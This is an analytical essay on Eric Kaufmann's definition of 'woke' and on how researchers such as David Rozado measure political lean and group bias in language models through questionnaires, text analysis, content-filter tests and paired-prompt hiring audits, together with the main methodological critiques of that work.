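# The evidence and methods behind Eric Kaufmann's claims of political bias in AI

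## What Kaufmann claims and whose research he draws on

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have tested whether the models' answers favour one political side. Many report a lean to the left, which Pomeroy (2024) treats as a fact to be explained in *Why Does Every Leading Large Language Model Lean Left Politically?* Some critics go further and call the models "woke". The political scientist Eric Kaufmann has given that word one of its more exact definitions, so his work can help clarify what the charge would mean and what evidence it would need.

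A political lean could enter a model at more than one stage of its development. The developer first trains a base model, which only continues text. It assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, and training adjusts those probabilities to fit the training text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both patterns occur in ordinary writing. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns the base model into an assistant or changes how it answers. The developer supplies examples of good replies, or asks people to rate competing replies and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. A left-leaning answer from a finished assistant could therefore come from the original text, the example replies or the raters' preferences, and researchers cannot determine which by testing the finished assistant alone.

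### Kaufmann and his definition of woke

Kaufmann is a Canadian professor of politics at the University of Buckingham in England. He moved there in 2023 after two decades at Birkbeck, University of London, according to Fountain's podcast page *Woke's 1960s Origins, the Race Taboo*. He directs Buckingham's Centre for Heterodox Social Science, whose aims he says include challenging progressive orthodoxies in academia and studying woke ideology critically. Hacking State's podcast page *Eric Kaufmann* lists him as an adjunct fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York.

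Kaufmann's 2024 book *The Third Awokening*, published in Britain as *Taboo*, sets out his account of woke. It defines woke in one sentence as "the making sacred of historically marginalized race, gender and sexual identity groups", a definition he repeated on The Dr. Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *Potential Solutions To Fix Mass Indoctrination* (2024) and in The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Eric Kaufmann Transcript* (2026). In an article for The Times he wrote of the "holy status" of the same groups, and he means the religious language seriously. He told The Atlas Society that under a taboo, anyone who crosses a single line is expelled, regardless of how serious the offence was, whether it was their first, or the context. He dates the taboo against racism to the mid-1960s and argues that other movements later borrowed its force for gender and sexuality.

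From this, Kaufmann derives what he calls "cultural socialism", which has two components. The first is equal outcomes, meaning that historically marginalised groups should have equal shares of income, university places and government contracts, even if this requires treating individuals unequally. His example is Harvard, which he says discriminates against Asian and white applicants to reach a target share of black students. The second is the protection of minority groups from emotional harm, which he says leads institutions to restrict speech through speech codes and cancellation. On The Dr. Jordan B. Peterson Podcast, he said the standard for offence is anything that the most sensitive member of such a group might find offensive.

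Critics contest both Kaufmann's definition of wokeness and his account of its history. *An Anatomy of the British War on Woke* (Davies and MacRae, 2023) places him among academics and commentators who frame wokeness as a pseudo-religion, and notes that he did so on British television in 2021. The political theorist Yascha Mounk accepts much of Kaufmann's description but objects to the role he gives the 1960s. In *Eric Kaufmann on “The Third Awokening”*, a conversation he published, Mounk argues that there is no problem with a society in which open racism disqualifies a speaker, and that the trouble began when people extended the charge to things that are not racist. Kaufmann agrees that society should frown on racism but objects that nothing limits false accusations. His agreement narrows what could count as evidence of bias in AI, since a model's refusal to write racial abuse is consistent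 with a norm Kaufmann accepts.

### What he has said about AI

Kaufmann discusses his book at length in the Peterson and Atlas Society interviews, but makes no claim about ChatGPT, Gemini or any other model in either. His closest remark is on The Dr. Jordan B. Peterson Podcast, where he calls technology firms, particularly search engines, natural monopolies that competition will not correct. In the Atlas Society interview, he lists technology corporations among the unaccountable institutions that have at times silenced speech. Both remarks are about the power of companies, not what AI systems write. The posts he published on his Substack newsletter between January and May 2025 appear from their titles to cover subjects such as Donald Trump, populism, the British Empire and the politics of psychology, and none of the titles mentions AI.

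There is no known dated statement by Kaufmann about an AI model, and no known test of one that he ran, though he may have commented on AI elsewhere, in a newspaper column, a social media post or the book itself. The case for political bias in AI therefore has to rest on other people's measurements, and someone would still have to argue for any link between those measurements and Kaufmann's theory.

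### Rozado, the joint study and the institutes

Kaufmann draws most on tests by David Rozado. According to *Raising AI*, a profile in the Otago Daily Times, Rozado is a computer scientist with a doctorate from the Autonomous University of Madrid who took a post at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand in 2015 and teaches AI and data science there. He has given political questionnaires to many AI models and also analysed their written answers.

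Speaking to Mounk, Kaufmann cites a different body of Rozado's work, which counts words in 175 million academic abstracts and 25 million newspaper articles from 1970 to 2020. As Kaufmann reports them, the counts show three waves of concern with prejudice in academic writing, in the late 1960s, around 1990 and from the mid-2010s, and only the last shows up clearly in the press. He takes this as evidence that social media carried academic ideas into journalism. He does not extend the argument to AI in the conversation, though one could, since models learn from large quantities of text and the text has changed. The counts alone would not justify that step, because they record how often words appear in print and do not show which texts a developer used or what fine-tuning did afterwards.

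Kaufmann and Rozado (2022) also worked together on *The increasing frequency of terms denoting political extremism*, a study of more than 30 million news and opinion articles from 54 American and British outlets. They chose matching pairs of terms, such as "far-right" and "far-left", and calculated each term's share of all words for each outlet and year. They used outside ratings to classify the outlets as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Between 2000 and 2019, left-leaning American outlets used the far-right terms 4.38 times as often as the far-left ones, and centrist outlets 3.33 times as often. Right-leaning American outlets used the far-left terms 1.56 times as often as the far-right ones. All ten British outlets, including the right-leaning ones, used the far-right terms more often.

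These ratios have two possible explanations. Journalists may exaggerate the extremism of people they dislike, or there may have been more far-right activity to report. *The Increasing Frequency of Terms Denoting Political Extremism* (2022) acknowledges that its observational method cannot determine which is correct. It also allows that right-wing outlets may have a wider vocabulary for the far left, which matched pairs of terms would miss. The popular versions have a sharper tone. Kaufmann and Rozado presented the findings in *The American Conservative* as *The Media's 'Far-Right' Obsession*, and Kaufmann wrote about the British results in the Manhattan Institute's *British Media Is Becoming More Divided and Hysterical*. Whoever chose the headlines, "obsession" and "hysterical" are judgements that the academic paper does not make. Research on bias in AI has the same limitation, since a count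 can establish that a model treats two things differently, but further evidence is needed to show whether the difference is unfair and where it came from.

The Manhattan Institute has published AI research as well as commentary, including Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025). Rozado opens by criticising the field's usual method, on the grounds that political orientation tests have their own biases and that making a model pick from listed answers does not resemble the way people normally use it. The institute has a clear political outlook, and on the Peterson podcast Kaufmann names it among the organisations whose model school curricula conservative governments could adopt.

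The Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI) is a smaller American research organisation founded by Richard Hanania. Kaufmann also cites Hanania's book on the growth of affirmative action when speaking to Peterson. CSPI published Kaufmann's 2021 report *Academic Freedom in Crisis*, which surveyed academics and doctoral students about political discrimination and self-censorship. The report provides no evidence about AI models. CSPI does not appear to have published a test of an AI system, although its full catalogue might contain one.

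The politics of these organisations are a reason to check closely who wrote the questions, how the researcher scored the answers, which groups the prompts compared, and whether teams with other political sympathies get the same result. They do not make a measurement wrong. Kaufmann would presumably want his opponents' work to get the same scrutiny, since he estimates that perhaps five percent of scholars in the softer social sciences are right of centre.

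### Two claims inside one word

Calling a model woke conflates two claims. The first is that it gives left-leaning answers to political questions. Researchers can examine this by asking the model such questions, or by analysing what it writes about policy, and comparing the results with a political scale or public opinion. The second is that the model treats groups of people unequally, say by writing a joke about men and refusing the same joke about women. Testing this requires paired prompts, which are identical except for the group named. Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems* has both kinds of bias in its title. It defines algorithmic bias as repeatable outputs that unfairly discriminate against one category of people or privilege another, which fits the second claim better.

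Either claim can be true without the other. A model might favour higher taxes and strict climate policy but treat jokes about every group the same way. Another might score as centrist on a political questionnaire but refuse requests about some groups that it accepts about others.

Kaufmann does not apply his definition of woke to AI models in the interviews described above, so connecting the two claims to it requires interpretation. Much of what a political questionnaire measures falls outside the definition. He told Peterson that he holds many centrist economic views, believes in the welfare state and thinks climate change is worth tackling to a degree, and he called left-liberalism "sane on the economy". A model that scores as left-wing because it supports public spending is therefore not woke in his sense. The relevant questions concern racial quotas, speech codes, the teaching of history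 and similar matters, and a single overall score can hide how the model answered them.

Whether a model "leans left" also depends on where the researcher puts the centre. Kaufmann says that in his surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada, the public opposes woke positions by about two to one across roughly 50 questions. A model that gave both sides equal weight on those questions would be to the left of the public, but neutral if the standard is balance. A report that a model leans left is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which standard it uses.

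Unequal treatment of groups comes closer to what Kaufmann describes, and his two components suggest where to look for it. With protection from emotional harm, a model or a separate content filter would block remarks about minority groups but allow equivalent remarks about majorities. A preference for equal outcomes might appear when a model ranks job applicants or recommends whom to admit to a university. His account also implies that some categories get more protection than others. He told The Atlas Society that gender and sexuality never became quite as sacred as race, and the National Association of Scholars' *The Rise of ‘Woke’*, a review essay, likens anti-black racism in his scheme to the Himalayas and prejudice against fat people to foothills. If models reproduce this pattern, their protection should be strongest for race and weaker for categories lower in the order. A test that found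 equal protection for all groups, or a different order, would count against the theory.

Kaufmann describes woke as a set of emotional attachments to particular race, gender and sexual identity groups, so some results that people cite as evidence of wokeness don't fit his definition. For example, a model that writes a poem praising one president but declines to praise his rival shows political favouritism, but presidents and parties are not identity groups of this kind. A test of a model's output can also show a pattern that resembles these attachments without showing that anything like them produced it.

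The meaning of "woke" can also change between studies. In February 2024 Rozado published a "wokeness ranking" of several models, based on their answers to a woke test from IDRLabs, a website that offers personality and political quizzes. The website chose the questions and decided which answers count as woke. A high rank supports the charge as Kaufmann would define it only if those questions concern the special status of the groups he names.

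## Political questionnaires and analysis of written answers

Rozado started with questionnaires written for people and later added written answers, so his studies show how much the result depends on the method.

### How a political orientation test works

The Political Compass, a free online questionnaire, is a common choice. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* The website weights the answers and adds them up to give two scores, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Both go from −10 to +10, and negative numbers mean left or libertarian.

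To give a political questionnaire to a model, a researcher has to put each statement into a prompt. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, placed each statement between an opening phrase and the permitted answers, and ended the prompt with a request to choose one. He picked the phrases at random from prepared sets so that no single wording would push all the answers one way. He also started a new chat for every statement so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. He used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to match each reply to a permitted answer, and its matches agreed with his own on 93% of a sample of 119 replies. He ran each test ten times per model and averaged the scores.

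Some replies match none of the permitted answers, often because the model states that it has no political preferences. How a researcher handles these replies can change the score. Suppose a test has ten items scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and a model answers seven at −1 and refuses three. If the researcher drops the refusals, the score is −7 ÷ 7 = −1. If the researcher counts them as zero, it is −7 ÷ 10 = −0.7. Replacing them with random answers also gives −0.7 on average, but a single run could score anywhere from −1.3 to −0.1. The researcher could also repeat the questions until the model answers, which would give −1 if the three new answers matched the other seven. A reader given only the score would not know that the model had refused three of the ten questions.

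Rozado asked a question up to ten times to get a valid answer. If that failed, he left it blank, or chose a random answer on the three tests that do not accept blanks. He needed a random answer only 105 times in 96,240 items, so random answers cannot explain his results. The repeated questions matter more. On average, 11% of the conversational models' replies were invalid, but this rose to 33% for GPT-4 and 31% for Claude Instant, mostly because those models declined to take a side. Someone who asked GPT-4 such a question once might well have received a refusal, but its score reflects the answer it gave on a later attempt.

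### From one chatbot to 24 models

Rozado first tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left-wing*, he tentatively concluded in December 2022 that OpenAI was correcting ChatGPT's political lean, then changed his mind after testing the version of 9 January 2023. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes that second round, in which he typed the questions from 15 tests into ChatGPT and entered its replies on the tests' websites. Fourteen tests rated the replies as left-leaning and one as moderate.

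ChatGPT's replies opposed the death penalty and supported abortion, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. Most of these positions fall outside Kaufmann's definition of woke. Two replies come closer to it, one saying that white people benefit from privilege and the other that much more needs to be done to achieve racial equality. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it usually replied that it had none. The brief also includes a test of OpenAI's content filter, but that test concerns the treatment of groups rather than political opinions.

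The 2024 study, published in *PLOS ONE*, was much larger. Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models between December 2023 and January 2024, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama. On the Political Compass they averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one. Most models scored as culturally liberal on the Political Spectrum Quiz's separate "culture war" scale, which is closer to Kaufmann's subject. On the Nolan Test, however, most models scored as centrist. Rozado had no explanation for this difference and called for more research into how valid such tests are.

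### Where the slant could come from

Rozado also gave the 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning creates the assistants' left-leaning slant, because the base models' answers were so incoherent. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's reading of a sample agreed with Rozado's only 56% of the time. The base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those produced by choosing answers at random. A base model could have absorbed a left-leaning slant from its training text and still score near the centre because it cannot follow the questionnaire. Rozado called these results inconclusive.

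Rozado's 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute makes the simple explanation less likely. Six base models again scored near the centre on questionnaires, but he found a mild lean to the left in the text they wrote. Some of the slant may therefore come from the training text. The assistants leaned further left than the base models. Rozado allows that fine-tuning may add to the slant, and that the slant may be easier to measure in a model that writes coherently. He mentions Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers as possible sources of the base models' lean, but thinks they make up only a small part of the training text and leaves the question open.

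RightWingGPT is a different kind of evidence, because Rozado built it himself. For the 2023 version, he fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, along with rephrased copies of the questions. The computing cost less than $300. The model consistently scored right of centre on political orientation tests that he had not used in the training.

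For the 2024 study, Rozado made a new version from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 31,848 pieces of text, including articles from *National Review* and extracts from Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He also trained a LeftWingGPT on left-leaning writers and a DepolarizingGPT meant to be moderate. All three models moved in the intended direction.

These models show that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change a model's political answers, and that a left-leaning result is not inevitable. They do not show that fine-tuning caused the lean in ChatGPT or Gemini. Nor do they show that any company wanted it, and Rozado warns against reading his results that way. The people who rate a model's replies may follow the norms of their own culture, or guess what their employer would like. Developers may also train new models on ChatGPT's output and so copy its lean, though Rozado doubts that this could account for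 all 24 models. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as a company's instructions to its raters.

### The four methods of the 2025 report

Rozado tested 20 conversational models in the 2025 report, along with the six base models and his own left-wing and right-wing ones. He began by comparing the models' vocabulary with that of American politicians, a method that earlier researchers had used on newspapers. He took remarks made in Congress between 2010 and 2022, removed common words, and counted the two-word phrases each party used. To find the most partisan phrases he calculated, for each one:

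χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² ÷ [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the number of times they used all other phrases. The result is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech, and it rises as the difference between the shares grows. Rozado used *New York Times* articles to remove phrases that are rare outside Congress, then kept the top 1,000 for each party. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are typical Democratic phrases, and "southern border" and "tax increases" are typical Republican ones.

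Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures. Rozado counted the partisan phrases in all this text and compared their frequencies with each party's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of frequencies P and Q, with M as their average, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence equals zero when the two sets are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models had negative scores, and the base models leaned the same way but much less.

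To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the scores with ratings of each outlet's politics by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The correlation was 0.80, which is good evidence that the method can order texts from left to right, but weaker evidence that zero on the scale is neutral. RightWingGPT, which Rozado had trained to be conservative, scored as only slightly Republican. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. If so, an even-handed text would get a negative score.

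For the second method, Rozado had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each of the same policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. He scored the labels −1, 0 and +1 and averaged them. Every conversational model produced mostly left-leaning recommendations. In an earlier study, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked 24 models for policy advice for the European Union and the United Kingdom, and more than 80% of the replies contained left-leaning proposals. Some of the British examples recommended mandatory diversity training and quotas for underrepresented groups. On civil rights, the models' most frequent terms included "hate speech" but not "free speech". These examples fit Kaufmann's account of equal outcomes and emotional protection better than any overall score does, but Rozado chose the policy examples as illustrations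 and did not count how often such proposals occurred.

A reader commenting on Rozado's article reasonably objects that people on the left may write more recommendations to governments than libertarians do, so the request itself could draw out left-leaning text. Another weakness is that the grader, GPT-4o-mini, belongs to the same family as GPT-4o, one of the more slanted models in Rozado's ranking. A slanted grader might misjudge where the centre is. Rozado defends automated grading by citing research in which models labelled text about as well as people did. A stronger check would be to have Republicans and Democrats label a sample of the same recommendations.

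The third method measures how favourably a model writes about public figures. GPT-4o-mini labelled each short text as negative, neutral or positive towards its subject, again on a scale from −1 to +1, and Rozado compared the averages for left-leaning and right-leaning figures. He took most of the figures' political labels from Wikipedia. The conversational models wrote more positively about the left-leaning figures.

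In the European study, the left-right gap depended heavily on what the models were writing about. Rozado found only a small difference for national leaders, with averages of +0.48 on the left and +0.36 on the right, and no consistent pattern across countries. For political parties, the averages were +0.71 and +0.15. The widest gap was between the far left, at +0.06, and the far right, at −0.77. An accurate text about a politician with a criminal conviction will sound negative, so separating slant from accuracy would require checking the texts' facts as well as their tone.

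Rozado's last method was the familiar political questionnaire. He gave each model three of them, including the Political Compass, ten times each. The conversational models again averaged left of centre on both economic and social questions.

Rozado combined the four results by converting each into a standard score, Z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, where x is the model's result, μ is the average across models and σ is the standard deviation, and then taking the mean of the four scores. This makes the different scales comparable, but each score now measures distance from the average model instead of from the scale's original zero. Suppose three models score −3, −4 and −5 on a scale where zero is the centre and negative scores lean left. Their standard scores are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so the first model gets a positive number even though it leans left. The combined index can therefore be used to rank the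 models, but only the separate results show whether they lean left at all.

Google made both the least slanted of the 20 models, the small Gemma 1.1 2b, and the most slanted, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grok was second least slanted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might change the order. The phrase counts also use the same texts as the policy and sentiment scores, so agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments. All these models are now old, but Rozado later found in *New results of state-of-the-art LLMs* that their successors still leaned left on questionnaires, with Grok-3 nearer the centre.

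### Forced choice and sensitivity to wording

Röttger and colleagues made the most detailed case against questionnaires. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that had used the Political Compass on models, ten had used prompts meant to force a choice. When they gave ten models the test's statements and four answer options without insisting on an answer, four of the models never chose an option. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 invalid replies they read, 63 presented arguments for both sides. A forced-choice test turns such replies into agreement or disagreement.

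They also asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b, to write opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements, taking a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed when they had to pick an option but mostly disagreed in writing. No statement showed the opposite change, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right. Questionnaires may therefore have exaggerated how left-wing these models were on economics.

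In 2024, Rozado accepted that forced choice was a valid concern and called for research on open-ended answers. Three of his four methods in 2025 used such answers, and the models still leaned left, so forced choice cannot fully explain the lean. Other researchers continue to use forced-choice tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that results from different tests lean in the same direction, but limits its conclusions to positions on that test. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists reliance on tests designed for people as a persistent weakness of the field.

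Critics also object that the results depend on how the prompt is worded. Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question, for example from asking how the model "perceives" a statement to asking it to "state" its opinion. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website in 2020. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such tests may resemble "spinning arrows" more than reliable instruments.

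Rozado replied that the models keep leaning in a similar direction. In his study, scores typically varied by only about 8% between repeated runs, even though the phrases around each statement changed. The two findings are compatible, because Rozado drew new phrases for every statement, so the effects of wording would tend to cancel out within a run. Röttger and colleagues instead kept one wording for a whole test and then compared tests. In their experiment, both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. The direction of the lean is therefore much better established than its size, and a difference of a point or two between models means little unless the researcher has varied the wording.

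Rozado is less convincing on order effects. Models can favour an option because of its position or label. Rozado argues that this should not matter much, partly because random answers to his tests score near the centre. But when the scoring is symmetrical, random answers average zero on every item, even if "agree" is always the left-wing answer, so this check would not detect a model that tends to pick the same option each time.

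### Motoki and colleagues and their critics

People sometimes cite another well-known criticism against Rozado, but it was a response to a different study, *More human than human* (2023). In that study, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues had ChatGPT answer the Political Compass as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They reported that ChatGPT's own answers resembled the Democrat's. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil with *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They put the test's 62 statements to ChatGPT without forcing a choice, and it declined to give an opinion on 84% of them when running GPT-4 and 53% when running GPT-3.5.

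Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the study had tested an older model, text-davinci-003, rather than ChatGPT. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, had described the study as research on "version 3.5". Narayanan and Kapoor added that the researchers put dozens of questions into one prompt and relied on the model to determine what Democrats and Republicans think. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that reversing the order in which the prompt named the two parties made the model's answers agree mostly with Republicans.

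Most of these criticisms do not apply to Rozado's work. His 2023 tests used ChatGPT itself, his 2024 study put each question in a separate chat, and neither depended on the model's impression of a Democrat. The objection to forced choice does apply, as does the broader point that how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use matters most, and outsiders cannot study that without data from the companies. Rozado's requests for policy advice are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but he still wrote them himself.

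### What counts as neutral

Rozado accepts that any method can be criticised for where it puts the centre, and he uses several in the hope that their errors will differ. Each method has its own midpoint. The Political Compass uses a zero point chosen by the website. The comparison with Congress uses the point where a model's language is equally close to both parties, and the analysis of policy proposals uses whatever GPT-4o-mini considers centrist. The sentiment score assumes that a neutral model would write equally warmly about both sides. Agreement between the methods makes it less likely that one badly placed midpoint explains the result, but it does not establish that any of the midpoints is right. Rozado also notes that his mostly American standpoint may not suit other countries.

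A model's score can also be compared with the public's. If the average person scored −1 on a test and a model scored −2, the model would be two points left of the test's centre but only one point left of the public. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used this approach in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They asked GPT-4 to answer 19 questions from a Pew Research Center survey as an average American would, repeated this 200 times, and compared the averages with the answers of real Americans. They then measured how closely each set of answers followed those of left-wing Americans. The regression coefficient was 0.75 for GPT-4's answers and 0.45 for those of the real average American.

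The real public was thus closer to the left than to the right on these questions, and GPT-4 placed it even further left. Comparing the model's answers with the public's avoids a questionnaire's arbitrary zero point, but it measures how accurately the model describes Americans rather than the opinions in its answers when it isn't given a role. Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the survey's themes from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The average version was closer to the left-wing one on most themes, but closer to the right-wing one on American military supremacy.

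## Paired prompts about groups, content filters and refusals

A political questionnaire needs a midpoint, and people can dispute where the researcher put it. Paired prompts avoid that problem. The researcher sends the model two requests that differ only in the group or political side named, and compares the results over many pairs. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail made the difference. The researcher still has to assume that the two requests deserve the same response. Few would object to that assumption for two otherwise identical loan applications, but people disagree about whether a joke about a majority is equivalent to the same joke about a minority.

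### OpenAI's content filter

Rozado used this method in the 2023 brief that also contained ChatGPT's questionnaire results. He tested OpenAI's content filter as it stood in January 2023. The filter was a separate model that checked text for several kinds of violation, including hateful or threatening comments and encouragement of self-harm, but Rozado looked only at the hate category. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group, identical except for the group's name.

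Negative sentences about women received much higher hate scores than the same sentences about men. Sentences about liberals scored higher than those about conservatives, and sentences about Democrats higher than those about Republicans. Other templates and adjective lists produced similar results. But the group named explained only about 8% of the variation in scores in the comparison of women with men, and about 2% in the comparison of the parties. Most of the variation came from the adjectives and templates.

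Rozado ranked nearly 80 group names by their average score. Disabled, black and gay people were near the top, and Republicans and wealthy people were at the bottom. The high scores for racial and sexual minorities fit Kaufmann's account, as do the low scores for poor and uneducated people, who fall outside his definition of woke. Other results fit less well, since disabled people came first and fat people, who should get only weak protection if Kaufmann is right, ranked above Hispanics and women.

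The ranking also depended on the word used for a group. "Blacks" came second, but "African Americans" came nineteenth. This may be because "blacks" is more common in abusive writing, and a classifier learns such associations from its training examples. The gap between women and men could have a similar cause if the examples contained more abuse of women. Rozado's test cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate choice by OpenAI to protect some groups more.

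The filter classified text but did not write ChatGPT's replies, so its scores are not the chat model's opinions. An application that used the filter could then block the text, warn the user or close the account. ChatGPT might decline to insult men even if the filter would let the insult through. The results are good evidence that one safeguard protected groups unequally in early 2023, but they do not show how a model would treat a man and a woman who applied for the same job.

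### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was a benefit in half the scenarios, such as a promotion, a university place, a mortgage or a donor organ, and a harm in the rest, such as a layoff, an eviction, a deportation or a harsher sentence. Rozado had models write 50 documents for each scenario, such as application letters or managers' reports, and put a name and a gender above each one. Each model then judged every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

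A model that judged only the documents would choose the same document both times, and so pick the woman once and the man once. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. For every 100 pairs, the woman won both times in about 13 more pairs than the man did. Most of the 20 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. The pooled results also showed a significant preference for women in every favourable scenario except the two medical ones. When Rozado removed the gender field and left only the names, the share of women chosen fell to 54.1%.

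In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, which is too close to an even split to matter much. Only relationship disputes showed a significant gap, with the models blaming the man more often.

Rozado then repeated the experiment with ethnicity. Most models showed no significant difference between black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates in the favourable scenarios. When he pooled the results from all the models, white candidates did worse by an extremely small margin, which disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field. He found no significant differences in the unfavourable scenarios. The Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026), a press release about the study, describes the effects overall as "measurable, albeit modest".

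These results do not fit Kaufmann's theory well. The theory implies that any favouritism should be strongest for race, but the models slightly preferred women and had almost no preference by ethnicity. Aiming for equal outcomes within the experiment would not explain the preference for women. Both sexes had the same documents overall because the labels were swapped, so a rule that aimed at equal outcomes would have produced a 50–50 split, as would a rule that ignored gender. A defender of Kaufmann could argue that the models were compensating women for disadvantages outside the experiment, but the choices alone cannot show that.

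The study's main weakness, as Rozado acknowledges, is that models wrote the documents, and real applications from men and women may differ in ways that these did not. The format also matters. In an earlier study of hiring, Rozado found that models favoured women when they compared two CVs side by side. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes that study as covering 22 models and 70 professions, with a preference for women in nearly all the models. Rozado found that the models came closer to parity when they assessed each CV separately, so an employer who asks a model to score applicants one at a time might see little of the effect.

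### Why the order has to be balanced

The order of the candidates affected the models' choices about as much as gender did. In the favourable gender scenarios, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. The effect of order was much weaker or absent in the unfavourable scenarios.

An order effect can look like a preference for a group. Suppose a model picks the first-listed person 60% of the time, regardless of group. If group A is listed first in all of 100 decisions, A wins 60 and B wins 40. Repeating the decisions with B listed first reverses those totals, so each group wins 100 of the 200 decisions and the apparent preference disappears.

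A real preference still shows up after this check. If a model chose A 65% of the time when A came first and 45% when A came second, the average would be 55%, five points above parity. The difference between 65% and 45% shows the effect of order.

Rozado left the documents in place and swapped the gender labels, so each gender came first once in every pair. The order effect therefore does not explain the preference for women. But a real applicant whose file comes second can still be at a disadvantage. For actual decisions, Rozado recommends running the model several times with the candidates in random order and averaging the results.

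### Why other audits find the opposite

Other researchers have found that models disadvantage women and black people. In *What's in a Name?*, first released in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 and several other models for advice about a named person, such as help with buying a bicycle from that person or estimating their chances in a chess match or an election. They put 40 names that Americans strongly associate with black or white men or women into each of 42 prompts, and ran each combination 100 times. This produced 168,000 answers from GPT-4, their main model.

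Names associated with black women received the worst results overall, and names associated with white men the best. When the prompt contained no other details, GPT-4 suggested a much lower opening offer for a bicycle or car if the seller had a typically black name. The one consistent exception was basketball, where the model favoured black athletes. The pattern looks like common American stereotypes, including the favourable one about basketball, rather than special protection for minorities.

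Adding information to the prompt did not always reduce the gaps between groups. A description of the house for sale introduced a racial gap. But when the prompt gave an estimated value, the offers for bicycles, cars and houses were virtually identical across groups.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained results closer to Rozado's. They ran a correspondence experiment, a method social scientists have long used to study discrimination by employers and landlords. Researchers send out applications that differ only in details that suggest race or gender, usually the name, and compare the responses. Gaebler and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and similar clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders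 and four racial groups. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. To check whether the result depended on the setup, the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, and the pattern held in each one.

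The results may conflict because explicit labels and names work differently. Developers train models to be careful about race, and Salinas and colleagues chose names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. A name is a less obvious cue, and it may also suggest age or social class. This could explain why the small ethnic difference Rozado found disappeared without the ethnicity field. It cannot explain the whole conflict, because Gaebler and colleagues also relied mainly on names and found an advantage for minorities, and Rozado's models still favoured women when names were the only cue.

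The task is probably more important. Rozado, like Gaebler and colleagues, gave the models detailed documents and asked them to judge merit. Salinas and colleagues mostly asked for a prediction or a price, often with very little information, so the models were more likely to rely on what they had learned about groups. A model might predict that a woman will be offered a lower salary because women often are, and still rate her application above a man's. Researchers who asked only for the salary would then reach the opposite conclusion from those who asked only for the rating.

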